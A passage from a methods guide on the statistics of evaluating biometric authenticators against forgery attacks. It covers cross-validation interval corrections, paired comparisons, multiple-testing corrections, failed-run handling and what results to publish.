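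Roth (2026) reports worse results in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*. Across about 1,800 public data sets, naive 95% intervals from five-fold cross-validation contained the target value only 55% of the time, and intervals with the Nadeau–Bengio correction about 76%. The best method, at 87%, used the standard deviation of the folds without dividing it by √5. Roth also calls this method "Conservative-Z", but it is different from the method of that name above.

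Part of Roth's shortfall comes from how he measured it. He took the "true" value from the held-out half of each data set, which was no larger than the half he cross-validated. If the two estimates are equally uncertain, even a perfect 95% interval around one will contain the other only about 83% of the time. By that standard, the corrected interval's 76% is not far off, but the naive interval's 55% is still poor. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues' results are the better guide here because their true values were much more precise. However, they excluded three data sources from their main averages because every method did badly on them, and they report those results separately.

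### What the average describes

A cross-validated error describes a procedure for building models. For ordinary linear regression, Bates and colleagues proved that it estimates the average error of models trained on many data sets more accurately than the error of the particular model fitted to the available data. With the same features, an estimate computed from a fresh set of outcomes would be just as informative about that model's error. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues found that confidence intervals covered the two kinds of error about equally often in practice, so for many methods the distinction changes the interval little.

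### When the splits divide people

All these methods assume independent samples, and Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues limit their conclusions to such data. When the data are split by person, the evaluator should therefore count people rather than recordings in the correction. With 12 test people and 48 training people, the test-to-training ratio is 0.25, however many recordings each person supplied.

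Even then the correction is approximate. Two random test groups of 12 from the same 60 people share 20% of their members on average, but only about 4% of their pairs. If false accepts come mostly from a few hubs, the results of two splits will have a correlation nearer 0.2. If they come from chance resemblances between particular pairs, the correlation will be nearer 0.04 and the corrected interval will be too wide. A false reject involves one person, so 0.2 is the more natural guess for the FRR. These figures don't account for anything that all 60 people share, such as one laboratory or one model of phone.

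If the claim concerns fixed victims, disjoint batches of attacker-known identities do not need this correction, so the ordinary standard error of the batch averages applies.

### Comparing two authenticators

To compare two authenticators, the evaluator should attack both with the same victims, batches and seeds, tune the attack equally hard against each, and analyse the differences. In the invented example below, each figure is the share of 100 attacks that succeeded (20 victims with five seeds each).

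| Batch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system (%) | 34 | 41 | 29 | 38 | 45 | 31 | 36 | 43 | 33 | 40 | 37.0 |
| New system (%) | 32 | 37 | 26 | 37 | 40 | 29 | 32 | 40 | 31 | 36 | 34.0 |
| Difference (points) | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3.0 |

The new system did better than the old one with every batch. The per-batch differences have a standard deviation of only 1.25 points, so their average has a standard error of 0.39 and a 95% interval of 2.1 to 3.9 points. The systems' separate 95% intervals are 33.2% to 40.8% for the old one and 30.6% to 37.4% for the new one. These overlap over more than half their length, and a reader who saw them on a bar chart would probably conclude that the systems are equally good.

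The two error bars are wide because the batches differ in strength. Pairing cancels that shared variation, as in the fixed-victim design. If the evaluator had used different batches for each system and obtained the same averages and spreads, the interval for the difference would have been −1.7 to 7.7 points.

Checking whether error bars overlap is a poor test for a difference between two systems, even when their results are independent. If two averages have the same standard error, their difference is significant at the 5% level once it exceeds 2.8 standard errors. Their 95% intervals overlap until the difference reaches 3.9 standard errors, so they can overlap even when the difference is significant. Bars that show one standard error stop overlapping at 2.0, before the difference becomes significant.

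Eve and colleagues give a real example with yes-or-no outcomes. In 50 repetitions, they checked whether cross-validation ranked two language models correctly. It did in 56% of repetitions with 20 splits and in 30% with five splits, and the two 95% intervals overlapped. However, in 27 repetitions only one of the two procedures ranked the models correctly, and in 20 of those 27 it was the 20-split procedure. If the procedures were equally good, a result at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. This calculation is called McNemar's test, and an evaluator comparing two authenticators can apply it to the victims for whom an attack succeeds against only one authenticator.

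When comparing two authenticators, using the same seeds helps less than using the same people. If the authenticators have different designs, the same seed may give a result that is better than average for one and worse than average for the other.

The interval of 2.1 to 3.9 points applies to new batches, but only for these 20 victims. If the benefit of the new system varies between victims with a standard deviation of 8 points, the standard error for new victims is about 1.8, and the interval widens to −0.8 to 6.8 points. The table therefore shows a clear improvement for the people tested, but another 20 might not benefit.

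### When repeated splits cannot separate two systems

If the runs are repeated splits of one data set, the evaluator has to apply the Nadeau–Bengio correction to the differences as well. Eve and colleagues tried this on three image-recognition networks, using between 30 and 800 tissue images and 50 repetitions for each data size. When they compared a network with itself, the corrected test gave false positives in fewer than 3% of cases on average. But it also missed most real differences. In the 14 comparisons where the networks truly differed, the test with 20 splits never detected the difference in nine, and detected it at most about a third of the time in the others.

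More splits didn't help because, as the earlier table shows, the corrected standard error with an 80/20 split can't fall below half the standard deviation of the differences. The average difference therefore has to be about as large as that standard deviation to count as significant. Even so, the averages over 20 splits in the same experiments often ranked the networks correctly, so a "not significant" result from a small study is weak evidence that two authenticators are equally secure. The remedy is to include more people in the study. More batches also help in a design with disjoint batches.

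### Many comparisons

A single comparison at the 5% level has a one-in-twenty chance of showing a difference where none exists. With 20 independent comparisons, the chance of at least one such result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Testing five variants of a defence against four attacks already produces 20 comparisons.

The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. It works even when the comparisons share victims and batches, but it misses many real differences. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Roth applied to 29 experiments, limits the expected share of false findings among those announced. The evaluator sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than its rank times 0.05/*m*, and accepts it and all those before it. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is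 no real difference.)

Suppose five defences have p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30. The first four pass an uncorrected test at the 0.05 level. The Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.01, and only the first passes. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure compares the p-values, in ascending order, with 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, and the first three pass.

Either method requires counting every comparison made, including those the paper leaves out. If one comparison matters most, the evaluator can name it before the test and judge it at the full 5% significance level, treating the rest as exploratory.

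### Failed runs and best runs

Networks sometimes fail to learn. Suppose eight of ten training runs produce an attack that succeeds 40% of the time, and the other two produce one that never succeeds. The average is 32% with the failures and 40% without them. The right figure depends on the attacker. An attacker who can test the forgeries on a surrogate system will notice a failure and train again, so 40% is realistic if the attacker's budget includes the extra training. For one who can't test them, 32% is the better estimate, because the attacker will sometimes go ahead with a useless attack. If a run instead stopped because a computer lost power, the evaluator should repeat it with the same seed.

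Leaving out failed runs can reverse a ranking. When Eve and colleagues trained two language models, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, to predict the star ratings of 3,000 reviews, XLM-RoBERTa scored higher on roughly 70% to 85% of single splits, but BERT had a slightly higher average because XLM-RoBERTa occasionally failed badly. Someone who discarded those failed runs would choose the model that is more likely to fail. The evaluator should fix the rule for excluding runs in advance, report how many were excluded, and give the result with and without them.

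Reporting only the best run is worse, because it brings back the selection bias described earlier. Choosing the best of ten independent runs would make the attack in the first example appear to succeed about 36% of the time instead of 30%. Roth found that choosing the best of five seeds raised a random forest's area under the ROC curve by 0.012, the best of ten by 0.016 and the best of 100 by 0.026. In a separate experiment, the best-of-ten gain was 0.045, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Logistic regression gained nothing, because it gives the same model whatever the seed. Roth also found a 10.4% chance that a different seed would reverse which of two algorithms looked better.

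An attacker may build ten attacks and use the best, so the evaluator can legitimately report the attack that did best on validation identities.

### A results line and the data behind it

The following example is a complete results line for the comparison of the old and new authenticators. Its error rates for genuine users and ordinary impostors are also invented.

> The attack succeeded within five tries in 370 of 1,000 cases against the old system (37.0%) and 340 of 1,000 against the new one (34.0%). For both systems, we used the same ten disjoint batches of 20 people known to the attacker, with the same five seeds per batch. The mean paired difference was 3.0 points, with a 95% t-interval of 2.1 to 3.9 for new batches and the same 20 victims, and −0.8 to 6.8 for new batches and new victims. The standard deviation of the difference between batches was 1.2 points. We froze both thresholds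 on 40 validation identities. The FRR was 5.2% for the old system and 5.4% for the new one, and the zero-effort FAR was 0.2% for both. Two of the 100 attack-training runs failed to learn, and we included them. This was the only comparison we planned in advance.

The most useful thing to publish with it is a table that has one row for each try:

| System | Victim | Batch | Seed | Try | Score | Threshold | Accepted |
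|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | V07 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.71 | No |
| New | V07 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.71 | Yes |

With five tries per attack, the full table has at most 10,000 rows. A reader can use it to recompute the interval, resample victims and batches, look for a hub or a vulnerable victim, and pair the results with those of a third authenticator tested on the same people. Genuine and zero-effort attempts need a similar table, with codes for the person making each attempt and the account holder.

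The evaluator should also publish each coded identity's role, the session and device for every sample, the seeds, the code, all settings tried during tuning, and a log of failed or excluded runs. None of this requires releasing anyone's face, voice or brainwaves, so evaluators can often share it even when they can't share the recordings.
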